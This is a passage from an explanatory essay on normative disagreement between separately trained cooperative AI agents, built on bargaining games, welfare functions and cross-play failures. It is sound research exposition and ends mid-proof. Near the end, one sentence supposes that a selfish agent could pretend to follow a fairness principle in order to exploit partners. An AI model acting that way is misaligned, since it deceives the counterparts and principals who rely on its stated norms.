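# Normative disagreement between independently trained AI agents: when cooperative agents follow different welfare functions

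## Cooperative agents and the choice between good outcomes

Normative disagreement is a form of cooperation failure between AI agents. It arises when separately trained agents each learn to cooperate, but use different principles to choose among outcomes that would benefit everyone. One agent may aim for the largest total gain, another for the best deal for whichever party does worse. Both are cooperative in the ordinary sense, but their actions may be incompatible when they interact, in which case everyone gets less than they would if the agents shared either principle.

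Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) present the problem through a few very small games in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Their motivating case is two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them and deploy those systems without consulting each other. Suppose one company makes a component that the other wants to buy. Each has given its agent some idea of a fair price, but the companies have never discussed what price would be fair.

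An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation that trains and deploys it to act on their behalf. People already delegate to AI agents in this way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives the examples of shopping assistants that make purchases and emerging marketplaces with AI agents on both sides of the trade. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the choice of an agent as a move in a game between principals, because what each principal gains depends on how its agent and the other principal's agent behave together.

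In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Clifton describes it as a self-enforcing contract, which each side wants to keep as long as it expects the other to. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The *disagreement point* is the set of payoffs the parties receive if they fail to coordinate or reach a deal.

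Suppose the component costs the seller 60 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer. Each agent names a price, and the sale goes through only if the prices match. Otherwise both gain zero, which is the disagreement point. If both name 75, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25, and neither can gain more by changing its price alone, because there would be no sale. The same is true at 65, 80 and 95. Each of these prices is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, but the seller prefers higher prices and the buyer prefers lower ones. A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences is a *bargaining problem*.

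### Three coordination games

Only some games with several good equilibria are bargaining problems, and only some of those are hard. Stastny and colleagues distinguish these cases using three games with the same rules. Two players simultaneously choose B or S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Pure coordination | Symmetric Bach-or-Stravinsky | Asymmetric Bach-or-Stravinsky |
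|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose S | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Mismatch | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In pure coordination, players need to match but don't care which match they reach, as with driving on the left or the right. Agents can still fail at this. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule for making way for an emergency vehicle (move right) and another on the Indian rule (move left). The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, a failure between agents that share a goal, and they expect it to ease as agents get better at communicating. When interests are identical, an agent has no reason to lie about what it will do, so the other can follow its announcement.

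The middle column is Bach or Stravinsky, which older texts call the Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but either would rather hear the wrong composer than go alone. The players have a conflict of interest, so this is a bargaining problem. The game is also symmetric, meaning that for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the players could also attain (b, a). They can therefore settle the conflict by tossing a fair coin that both can see, and playing B on heads and S on tails. Each expects 2.5, for the same total of 5 as either match, and neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a mismatch gives both players nothing. Game theorists call an arrangement in which players tie their actions to a signal in this way a correlated equilibrium. It is hard to think of a fair-minded objection to the coin toss, since it is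 as good as either match under a principle based only on the total, and better under one that also gives weight to equality.

The players need a shared coin. Without one, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each choose its own favourite with probability 3/5. They then match 48% of the time and expect 1.2 each, which is less than either would get by matching on the other's favourite. Over repeated rounds, the players can take turns instead of using a coin, but agents do not always manage this. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4, then a leading model, could not follow the simple convention of alternating.

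In the asymmetric version, which is used from here on, matching on B pays (4, 1), matching on S pays (2, 2), and no outcome pays (1, 4) to balance the first. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S. Someone who cares about the total payoff will choose B, which totals 5 rather than 4, while someone who cares about the worse-off player will choose S, which gives that player 2 rather than 1. The coin flip does best by a third standard, the product of the two players' gains, but it gives player 1 an expected 3 and player 2 an expected 1.5, so it is no longer an obvious neutral choice. A *welfare function* is a rule like these, which scores outcomes by the payoffs of all parties and so picks out one as collectively best.

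An announcement does not solve the problem here either. If player 1's agent declares that it will play B, player 2's agent has to decide whether this is a helpful signal or an opening demand. Hammond and colleagues would classify a failure in this game as conflict, a term they use broadly for cases in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. They warn that such failures, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems become more capable.

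### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor guide

Much of the research on cooperation between learning agents has used the Prisoner's Dilemma or games like it. In the version that Affonso uses, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the difficulty is the temptation to defect. It is clear what cooperating would mean, so two developers who had never spoken could both aim for (3, 3), train agents that cooperate first and punish defection, and reasonably expect those agents to cooperate with each other.

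The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has efficient equilibria other than constant mutual cooperation. Patient players could alternate between (3, 3) and (5, 0), for average payoffs of 4 and 1.5, and enforce this by threatening mutual defection. But the game's symmetry makes (3, 3) stand out. This matters to Stastny and colleagues because developers can easily choose compatible agents without talking to each other when there is a single salient notion of cooperation.

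In the running game, a player that switches alone from a match on either B or S drops to zero, so neither player is tempted to switch. The difficulty is choosing between B and S, and an agent would get no help with that choice from having perfect self-restraint or being able to detect cheating flawlessly.

Results for language models partly fit this pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma but reports the reverse in coordination games. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models high-stakes scenarios built around standard two-player games and counted how often the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 68% of the Battle of the Sexes ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 84% and 44%. Gemini 3 Flash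 did better in the Battle of the Sexes (57%) than in the Prisoner's Dilemma (18%). Two players who each flipped a private coin would match half the time in the Battle of the Sexes, so even 68% is not far above chance. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for newer models are probably different.

The benchmark cannot detect differences of principle between agents. Cobben and colleagues restricted it to symmetric games, and the three welfare functions they considered agreed on the best outcome in every scenario except Chicken, a game of brinkmanship. When agents fail in the benchmark's Battle of the Sexes, for example, they have only failed to match each other's choices.

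Affonso comes closer to the question with 25 models and 38 games. Rates of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but they did little to predict how much a model claimed in bargaining. Against other models, demands clustered between 32% and 51% of the sum on offer, whether the model cooperated often or rarely. Cooperation and bargaining may be more closely related than this suggests. Anthropic's models, several of which cooperated often, demanded 32 to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models, which include those that cooperated least, demanded more. The matches between models also covered only 16 of the 25, most of them cheaper versions. Even with these caveats, a model's Prisoner's Dilemma score is a poor basis for choosing it as a negotiating agent.

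### Defining normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have independently trained agents on inconsistent welfare functions, meaning ones that select incompatible outcomes. Two agents with different principles conflict only in games like the asymmetric one, where those principles recommend different outcomes. In many other games the recommendations are the same, so the agents may never notice that their principles differ. Stastny and colleagues draw a parallel with climate policy, where disagreements about fairness hinder international cooperation.

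An agent that insists on a particular outcome may be acting out of selfishness rather than principle. Take a version of the game in which one match gives payoffs of (15, 10) and the other gives (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, and player 2 gets one more point from the second. But the second has a lower total, a wider gap between the players and a worse result for whoever does worst. No impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would choose it, so an agent that insists on (1, 11) is being selfish.

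In the running game, an outside observer may be unable to tell selfishness from principle. Player 1's agent might insist on B because B has the larger total, or because B gives its own principal 4. Companies may tend to adopt whichever theory of fairness benefits them most, and the definition does not rule this out. But the agents can fail to coordinate even when neither is selfish. If player 1's agent aims to help the worse-off party and player 2's agent aims to maximise the total, player 1's agent plays S, giving up any chance of 4 for its principal. Player 2's agent plays B, even though its principal would get only 1 from a match on B. Their choices do not match, so both principals get nothing, although each agent aimed for the match that was worse for its own principal.

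Defection differs from normative disagreement because a defector breaks a cooperative arrangement for its own gain. Punishment, when it works, takes that gain away. An agent that plays S on principle gains nothing from the mismatch, so punishment has no gain to remove. However, agents trained to punish may be unable to distinguish the two cases. In one of the more complex games studied by Stastny and colleagues, agents classified moves that served an impartial welfare function as defection and punished them.

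The problem remains even when agents know each other's payoffs. The 2021 paper assumes that each agent fully knows the other's rewards, yet the two can still rank (4, 1) and (2, 2) differently. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since principals have reasons to hide or misstate what they want. Failures between deployed agents will probably often involve both disagreement and missing information, and the two will be hard to tell apart.

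Hammond and colleagues note that the idea of always being able to identify the "right" equilibrium is contentious, so training every agent on the right principle may not be possible. The two companies could instead have trained their agents on any principle they both accepted, right or wrong, but they did not agree on one.

They may also not find out that they skipped it until the agents are in use. *Self-play* tests agents with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play* tests them with partners from a separate training process. Two total-maximising agents that trained together will match on B every time, and two agents that protect the worse-off party will match on S every time, so each company sees perfect results in self-play. But when one agent from each pair is matched with the other, they score zero. Cross-play can also fail between agents with the same welfare function, because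 two training runs can settle on different conventions. Stastny and colleagues therefore measure cross-play separately for agents that share a welfare function and for agents that do not, which gives an estimate of how much of the damage comes from differing welfare functions.

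## What each welfare function selects

Suppose both players in the running game see the result of a weighted coin flip and use it to match on B with probability p and on S otherwise. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2 + 2p, and player 2's is 2 − p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoffs move in a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1), and player 1 gains two points for each point player 2 loses. Every outcome on that line is Pareto-optimal, so choosing a welfare function in this game means choosing p.

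The table shows which outcome each of four well-known welfare functions selects. In the formulas, u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, which are zero here. a₁ and a₂ are the most each player could get from any deal that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement, which here are 4 and 2.

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Choice of p | Payoffs |
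|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ | 0 | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |

The total is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The smaller gain is always player 2's, 2 − p, which is largest at p = 0. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at 4.5 when p is 1/2, compared with 4 for either match alone. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule equalizes the fraction of their largest possible gain that each player gets. These fractions are (1 + p)/2 and (2 − p)/2, which both equal three quarters at p = 1/2.

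### The case for each rule

The modern argument for maximising total utility comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). If you are rational about risk and judge social arrangements as if you had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, you will prefer the arrangement with the highest average utility. When the number of people is fixed, that arrangement also has the highest total.

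Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not need this thought experiment. As Mongin (1994) states it, suppose that every individual and an outside observer follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not fix the weights, and the choice in the running game depends on them. Moving from S to B gives player 1 two points and takes one from player 2, so a weighted total favours B only if player 2's weight is less than twice player 1's. Equal weights need a separate justification, such as the equal chance of being anyone.

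Kalai's 1977 argument for the egalitarian rule is that, given some modest requirements such as treating symmetric players alike, it is the only rule that never makes anyone worse off when new options appear (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). Under any other rule that meets those requirements, a player could have a reason to block an improvement. One of the requirements is only a weak form of Pareto optimality. If one match gave payoffs of (2, 2) and another gave (3, 2), a strict equal-gains rule could choose (2, 2), even though (3, 2) is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by applying the egalitarian rule only to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

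In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) mainly asked what two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from a negotiation. He required that they never settle for an outcome when another would be better for both, that they get equal payoffs in a symmetric problem, and that the units of their payoffs make no difference. He added a fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and proved that only the product rule meets all four.

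Nash's example shows that maximizing the product of two people's gains can mean accepting a smaller total for a more equal split. Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and under the rule Bill gives Jack a ball that Bill values at 2 and Jack values at 1. The full deal leaves Bill with a gain of 12 and Jack with a gain of 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which is a larger total (18 rather than 17) but a smaller product (56 rather than 60).

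*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps Nash's first three axioms but replaces independence with a requirement about what happens when the players' opportunities grow. This requirement is weaker than the one behind the egalitarian rule. The four axioms again lead to a single rule, which gives both players the same fraction of the best they could have hoped for.

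### Comparing payoffs between players

Utility numbers that represent someone's choices between gambles have no natural unit. Nash points out that if a function u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Multiplying player 2's payoffs in the running game by four therefore leaves player 2's choices unchanged, but B now gives (4, 4) and S gives (2, 8). The utilitarian rule switches to S, which has the larger total, 10 against 8. The egalitarian rule switches to B, where the worse-off player gets 4 rather than 2. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select p = 1/2, because rescaling multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves the fractions unchanged.

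The first two rules therefore need payoffs that can be compared between players. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates two kinds of comparison. Maximising a total requires knowing whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss, but not who is better off overall. Rawls's maximin principle, which favours the worst-off person, requires knowing who is worst off overall, but not how one person's gain compares with another's loss. The egalitarian rule in bargaining theory differs slightly from Rawls's because it compares gains over the disagreement point. If player 2 had 3 extra points in every outcome, including a mismatch, the payoffs would be (4, 4) for B and (2, 5) for S. Maximin would then select B, but the egalitarian rule would still select S because the gains are unchanged.

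Many economists doubt that such comparisons mean anything, but Harsanyi thought they exaggerated the difficulty. Someone with a spare concert ticket asks which friend would enjoy it most, and the question is meaningful even if they get the answer wrong. He accepted that we may be unable to make some comparisons, such as judging how much other people enjoy a kind of abstract art that we don't.

This problem arises in practice with trained agents, because a developer can multiply all of an agent's rewards by four without changing which behaviour is best for that agent. Two developers could therefore both decide to maximise total payoff and still choose different outcomes if they have not agreed on the units.

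Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a split at the core of bargaining theory. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, the size of the numbers has no meaning, while under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules it measures something real, such as willingness to pay. The split also explains why Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree in the running game. Halving player 1's payoffs makes the game symmetric, with matches worth (2, 1) and (1, 2). Any Pareto-optimal rule that ignores units and treats symmetric players alike must then choose the fair coin. The coin toss is therefore the neutral choice for someone who thinks the units carry no information.

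Payments between the players can remove most of the conflict. Suppose the payoffs in the running game are money, which the players value roughly linearly, and player 1 can pay player 2. They can match on B, for a total of 5, and player 1 can hand over 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. This outcome satisfies all four rules, although any other division of the 5 satisfies the utilitarian rule equally well. Nash likewise concluded that bargainers with a common currency should pick the deal with the largest total and take equal profits. In the sale of the component from the previous section, every price between 60 and 100 gives a total gain of 40, so the utilitarian rule does not favor any of them, while the other three rules all select 80. The four rules can select different outcomes when players cannot make such payments or their principals will not allow them.

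### Independence and monotonicity

Independence of irrelevant alternatives says that if the players would choose an outcome from a set of options, they should still choose it if some of the other options are removed. Nash argued that two people who agree on a fair bargain should be willing to promise not to consider some of the bargains they passed over.

Suppose a regulator forbids any arrangement in the running game that gives player 1 more than 3 on average. The Nash rule still selects (3, 1.5), which remains allowed. But the most player 1 can get has fallen from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to p = 2/7, with payoffs of about (2.57, 1.71). Whether this shift is a flaw depends on whether player 1's claim to 3 rested partly on being able to get 4. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti considers independence a reasonable demand on one person's choices but finds it hard to see as a compelling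 demand on a fair arbitrator.

Monotonicity concerns what happens when options are added or improved. If the running game gains a third action, C, and matching on C gives (3.5, 1.4), neither player's best hope changes. The Nash rule now selects C, so player 2 drops from 1.5 to 1.4 only because an option was added. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now selects a mixture of S and C that gives about (3.11, 1.56), so both players gain. This rule satisfies *individual monotonicity*, which means that a player never loses when the options expand and the other player's best hope stays the same.

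*Resource monotonicity* is stricter. Stastny and colleagues define it as requiring that raising the payoffs of any outcome not make any agent worse off. They list the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as satisfying it, but the running game is a counterexample. If B's payoffs rise from (4, 1) to (6, 1), the rule moves to p = 4/7 and player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.43. Kıbrıs also reports that the rule violates the strong form of monotonicity. Under the Nash rule, the same change leaves player 2 with even less, 1.25 at p = 3/4. The utilitarian rule fails too. If B paid only (2.5, 1), that rule would choose S, and raising B to (4, 1) would cut player 2's payoff from 2 to 1. The egalitarian rule stays at (2, 2) in all these cases.

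| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the units of payoffs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resource monotonicity | No | Yes | No | No |

No column has a "yes" in every row, and no other rule would either. Among Pareto-optimal rules that treat symmetric players alike and don't depend on the units of each player's payoffs, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies individual monotonicity. Satisfying both requires comparing payoffs between players. The egalitarian rule does this and fails only the test of not depending on units, but that test matters a great deal to developers who have no agreed way to compare payoffs, so counting axioms is a poor way to choose a rule.

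The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point. If player 2 could get 1.5 from a mismatch, the rule would still select B, which gives player 2 only 1. Kıbrıs notes that restricting the rule to deals that both sides prefer to disagreement solves this problem.

### A sliding scale between total and equality

Economists and network engineers often use a family of welfare functions called *α-fairness*, in which a number α sets how much priority goes to the worse-off player. With the disagreement point at zero, the function adds up u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the players, where u is a player's payoff, or log u when α is 1. An extra point for a player who already has u adds u^(−α) to the score. At α = 0 every point counts the same, which gives the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product, which gives the Nash rule. As α grows, the worse-off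 player's points count for relatively more, and the choice approaches the egalitarian one.

In the running game, raising p gives player 1 two points for each point it takes from player 2. The best p is therefore where two points for player 1 add exactly as much as one point for player 2:

2(2 + 2p)^(−α) = (2 − p)^(−α)

Rearranging gives (2 + 2p)/(2 − p) = 2^(1/α). Call the right-hand side k. It is the ratio of player 1's payoff to player 2's at the best outcome, and solving for p gives

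p = 2(k − 1)/(k + 2), capped at 1.

| α | 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best p | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The cap applies when k is at least 4, which means α is at most 0.5. An agent can therefore give some priority to the worse-off player and still make the same choice as a pure utilitarian. Above 0.5, the size of the disagreement depends on how far apart the agents' α values are. An agent with α = 0.9 selects a p of about 0.56 and one with α = 1.1 selects about 0.45, so it seems they could easily compromise.

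This depends on having the shared coin. Bargaining theory usually assumes that players can agree on lotteries, but Mariotti notes that they may have no such device or may be unwilling to use one. If the only options are a plain match on B or a plain match on S, welfare functions with α below 1 select B and those with α above 1 select S. B scores (x² + 1)/(1 − α) and S scores 2x/(1 − α), where x = 2^(1−α). B's score minus S's is (x − 1)²/(1 − α), which is positive when α is below 1 and negative when it is above. The agents with α of 0.9 and 1.1 now want opposite matches, and an agent that follows the Nash rule is indifferent.

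### Outcomes that impartial rules exclude

In the earlier game with matches of (15, 10) and (1, 11), an impartial rule never selects (1, 11), however it weighs totals against equality. Under an impartial rule, (15, 10) is as good as (10, 15), which swaps the players' payoffs. Both players do better in (10, 15) than in (1, 11). Mariotti calls this test the Suppes-Sen principle, after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen.

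With a shared coin, the test excludes more than the one match. Let q be the probability of (15, 10), so that the players expect 1 + 14q and 11 − q. For any q below 2/3, player 2 expects more than player 1, and swapping the payoffs of some other lottery would make both better off. Every lottery with q of at least 2/3 passes the test, including those the four rules select. The egalitarian rule selects q = 2/3, where both players expect about 10.3, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects about 0.91, and the utilitarian and Nash rules select 1. In the running game, the test excludes nothing, because player 2 never expects more than player 1 and so swapping the payoffs of one lottery never improves on another for both players.

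Mariotti uses the same test to defend the Nash rule as a standard of fairness, against critics who regard it only as a prediction about rational bargainers. He imagines an arbitrator who thinks payoffs are comparable in principle but does not know the exchange rate between them. The arbitrator wants a rule that ignores units and passes the test whatever the exchange rate is. Mariotti proves that only the Nash rule does this. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can fail the test even though it treats the players alike. In one of his examples, it selects about (0.78, 0.69) when (0.725, 0.8) is available. Swapping the payoffs in the second pair gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both players than the selected pair.

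The argument is good for an arbitrator who doesn't know the exchange rate, but it gives an arbitrator who does know it no reason to ignore it. The Nash rule is also awkward as a theory of fairness because it can give negotiators worse deals for being cautious about risk. It is believable that cautious negotiators get worse deals, but much harder to see why they deserve them. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union wants a candidate country to charge a low tariff and the candidate wants a high one. When both sides are neutral about risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the candidate becomes more cautious in the way Kıbrıs specifies, the tariff falls to 1/3 under the Nash rule and to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

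### Measuring how far two rules disagree

Stastny and colleagues suggest in passing that the degree of normative disagreement in a game could be measured as the difference between the highest attainable utilitarian score and the highest attainable egalitarian score. In the running game this is 5 − 2 = 3. But the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier also gets 3, because mutual cooperation at (3, 3) has a total of 6 and a minimum of 3. Both rules choose mutual cooperation there, so they do not disagree. The measure subtracts a minimum from a sum, so it mostly reflects how large the payoffs are.

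*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) compares the choices instead of the scores. It calls an allocation problem non-degenerate if no single allocation is best under every welfare function considered. This test correctly classifies the Prisoner's Dilemma as degenerate and the running game as non-degenerate. However, it gives only a yes or no, and the result depends on which functions are included. In the (15, 10) game, for example, the utilitarian and Nash functions agree, and disagreement appears only when the egalitarian function is added.

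A graded alternative is to measure how far each welfare function falls below its maximum at the outcome the other function selects. Stastny and colleagues score their experiments similarly, dividing the welfare that agents achieve by the most they could have achieved, both measured from the disagreement point.

| Game | Difference between the maximum scores | Utilitarian loss under the egalitarian choice | Egalitarian loss under the utilitarian choice |
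|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Running game | 3 | 20% | 50% |
| (15, 10) against (1, 11) | 14.7 | 17% | 3% |

The last game has almost five times as much disagreement as the running game when measured by the difference between maximum scores, but less when measured by the losses, because (15, 10) is nearly as good for the worse-off player as the egalitarian choice. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the difference between maximum scores by ten but leaves the losses unchanged.

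Even the losses depend on how the two players' payoffs compare. Doubling player 2's payoffs in the running game makes the matches worth (4, 2) and (2, 4). The total is then 6 for every p, and a fair coin gives each player 3, the highest expected payoff the worse-off player can get. The fair coin is optimal under all four rules, so the disagreement disappears, although neither player's preferences have changed.

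## How differing welfare functions produce failure

Suppose two developers agree on how to compare the players' payoffs, so they can differ only in their choice of welfare function. Each developer trains a pair of agents on the running game until they reliably reach the outcome selected by the developer's welfare function, then deploys one of them. A utilitarian agent learns to play B, and an egalitarian agent learns to play S. A Nash agent learns to follow a shared fair coin, playing B on heads and S on tails. The other two types also see the coin but ignore it.

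The table gives the expected payoffs for each pairing, with player 1's first.

| Player 1's agent | Utilitarian partner | Nash partner | Egalitarian partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Nash | 2, 0.5 | 3, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| Egalitarian | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

On the diagonal, both agents follow the same welfare function and do as well as they did in training. A utilitarian agent and a Nash agent match only on heads, so each principal gets half the payoff from a match on B. An egalitarian agent and a Nash agent match only on tails, so each principal gets half the payoff from a match on S. A utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent never match.

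As in the earlier example, the last pairing (the bottom-left corner) scores zero even though each agent's principle favours the other side's principal. If two agents whose principles favoured their own side both became more generous at once, they would only move from the top-right corner to the bottom-left.

Suppose the developers choose among the three welfare functions at random. If they choose separately, player 1's principal expects a payoff of about 1.67 and player 2's about 0.83. If they make one random choice together, the principals expect 3 and 1.5. Choosing separately therefore lowers each principal's expected payoff by 44%.

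Against either of the other two, a Nash agent avoids scoring zero but gets only half of what an agent with the partner's principle would get. If the partner is equally likely to be any of the three, player 1's principal expects 2 from either a Nash agent or a utilitarian one. Even two Nash agents can fail if they have no shared coin and have learned to take turns instead. If one starts with B and the other with S, they never match.

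A mismatch is not an equilibrium. If player 1's agent plays B and player 2's plays S, either principal would gain if its own agent switched. The switch would also score higher on that agent's own welfare function. A match on S scores 4 on the utilitarian measure and a match on B scores 1 on the egalitarian measure, while a mismatch scores 0 on both. But these agents trained with partners that always went along with their choice, so they never had to learn when to switch. If both switched in the same round, they would mismatch again.

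### Choosing a welfare function is also a bargaining problem

Choosing a welfare function is also a bargaining problem, so developers may not avoid these failures by thinking carefully about which one to use. Clifton views deployment as a game between principals, who here are the developers, and the table above shows that game. Each entry on the diagonal is a strict equilibrium, so a principal who switches alone does worse. All three equilibria are Pareto-optimal, but the principals rank them differently. Player 1's principal likes the utilitarian equilibrium best, then the Nash one, then the egalitarian one, and player 2's principal has the opposite order.

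The developers could apply a welfare function to this new problem, but each function selects its own equilibrium. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian equilibria have payoff totals of 5, 4.5 and 4, so the utilitarian function selects the first. The payoff products are 4, 4.5 and 4, so the Nash function selects the second. The smaller payoffs are 1, 1.5 and 2, so the egalitarian function selects the third. If the developers then try to choose a welfare function for choosing between welfare functions, they face the same options with the same payoffs.

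In another equilibrium, the developers choose at random. Player 1's developer deploys a utilitarian agent with probability 2/3 and an egalitarian one otherwise, and player 2's developer does the reverse. Their agents then match only 4/9 of the time, and the expected payoffs are about 1.33 and 0.67. Both principals would do better under any of the three strict equilibria.

Stastny and colleagues allow for "higher-order" norms, which are norms for choosing between norms, but they recognise that agents may differ over these too. An agreement at any level would end this regress, and developers who can talk to each other before deployment can reach one.

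### Mistaking disagreement for defection

Nobody gains from a mismatch in the running game, so an agent has little reason to treat one as cheating. In many other situations, a partner can gain by departing from an arrangement. Suppose the agents meet repeatedly. In each round, they can do a joint job with payoffs (4, 1), or player 2's agent can take a solo job with payoffs (0, 3). Either agent can also stall, which leaves both principals with nothing for that round.

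The three rules select the same average payoffs as in the running game. Under the utilitarian rule, the agents do the joint job every round, which yields (4, 1). Under the egalitarian rule, player 2's agent takes the solo job every second round, which averages (2, 2). Under the Nash rule, player 2's agent takes the solo job every fourth round, which averages (3, 1.5).

With each solo job, player 2's principal gains two points and player 1's principal loses four. A selfish agent would take the solo job every round if it could, so player 1's developer has a good reason to train an agent that punishes defection. But the first time player 2's agent takes the solo job, its choice doesn't reveal whether it is selfish or egalitarian.

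Suppose player 1's agent is utilitarian and stalls for three rounds after every solo job. Player 2's principal then loses three points, more than the two it gained, so a selfish agent that understood the policy would stop. An egalitarian agent with a fixed policy might wait for the stalling to end and then carry on as before. Every five rounds would then contain one joint job, one solo job and three stalled rounds, and each principal would average 0.8 points per round. Player 2's principal would be worse off than under the utilitarian arrangement, and player 1's would be much worse off than under either the utilitarian or the egalitarian one.

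The conflict could get worse, because the egalitarian agent may have its own policy for punishing defection. By its standards, the arrangement allowed taking the solo job but not stalling. Stastny and colleagues define a norm by three parts: the behaviour it allows, a test for departures from that behaviour, and a punishment for them. Two agents whose norms allow different behaviour can each apply their own test correctly and conclude that the other defected.

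The algorithm that Stastny and colleagues used for some of their agents can punish defection but has no response to a mismatch that brings the partner no gain. This algorithm, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy for a chosen welfare function and a policy for punishing the partner. During play, it compares the reward from the partner's actual move with the reward from the move it considers cooperative, and it punishes a partner that gains too much from its departures. In the running game, a partner that causes a mismatch gets nothing, so the algorithm does not count this as defection, and the agents keep mismatching.

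Their Asymmetric Bargaining Coin Game is more like the game with the solo job. Two agents move around a grid collecting coins, and they can collect a "Cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together. Only the player whose colour matches a "Disagreement" coin can collect it. The total payoff is largest if they always take the Cooperation coin, but this benefits one player more than the other. Under a welfare function that also gives weight to equality, the other player can sometimes take a Disagreement coin. This is the game mentioned earlier, in which agents punished moves that served an impartial welfare function.

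The same mistake is possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 70% of the time. An agent trained to expect full cooperation could easily take the second player's defections for cheating. The paper notes that strategies from different equilibria typically do not cooperate with each other.

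Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should respond differently to normative disagreement and defection. This is sensible, but it requires an agent to recognise principles other than its own. It also gives a selfish agent a reason to pretend to follow one of those principles, since player 2's principal gets twice as much when player 2 takes the solo job every second round as when it never does.

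### How punishment can become permanent

Stastny and colleagues prove that two agents can punish each other forever even though each follows a policy optimal for its own welfare function. Their Proposition 1 concerns an asymmetric bargaining problem that the players repeat indefinitely with the same payoffs each round. The two welfare functions are incompatible, which means that if one player follows a policy for the first and the other follows a policy for the second, some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for neither.

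The proposition makes two further assumptions. First, each welfare function has an optimal pair of policies that involves no randomness. Second, each player's *minimax payoff* is strictly lower than the payoff it would get if both players followed its own agent's welfare function. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other player can hold it to by repeating one action, when the player being held down responds as well as it can.

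Under these assumptions, there are optimal policies for the two welfare functions and a round t such that, from t onwards, neither player gets more than its minimax payoff:

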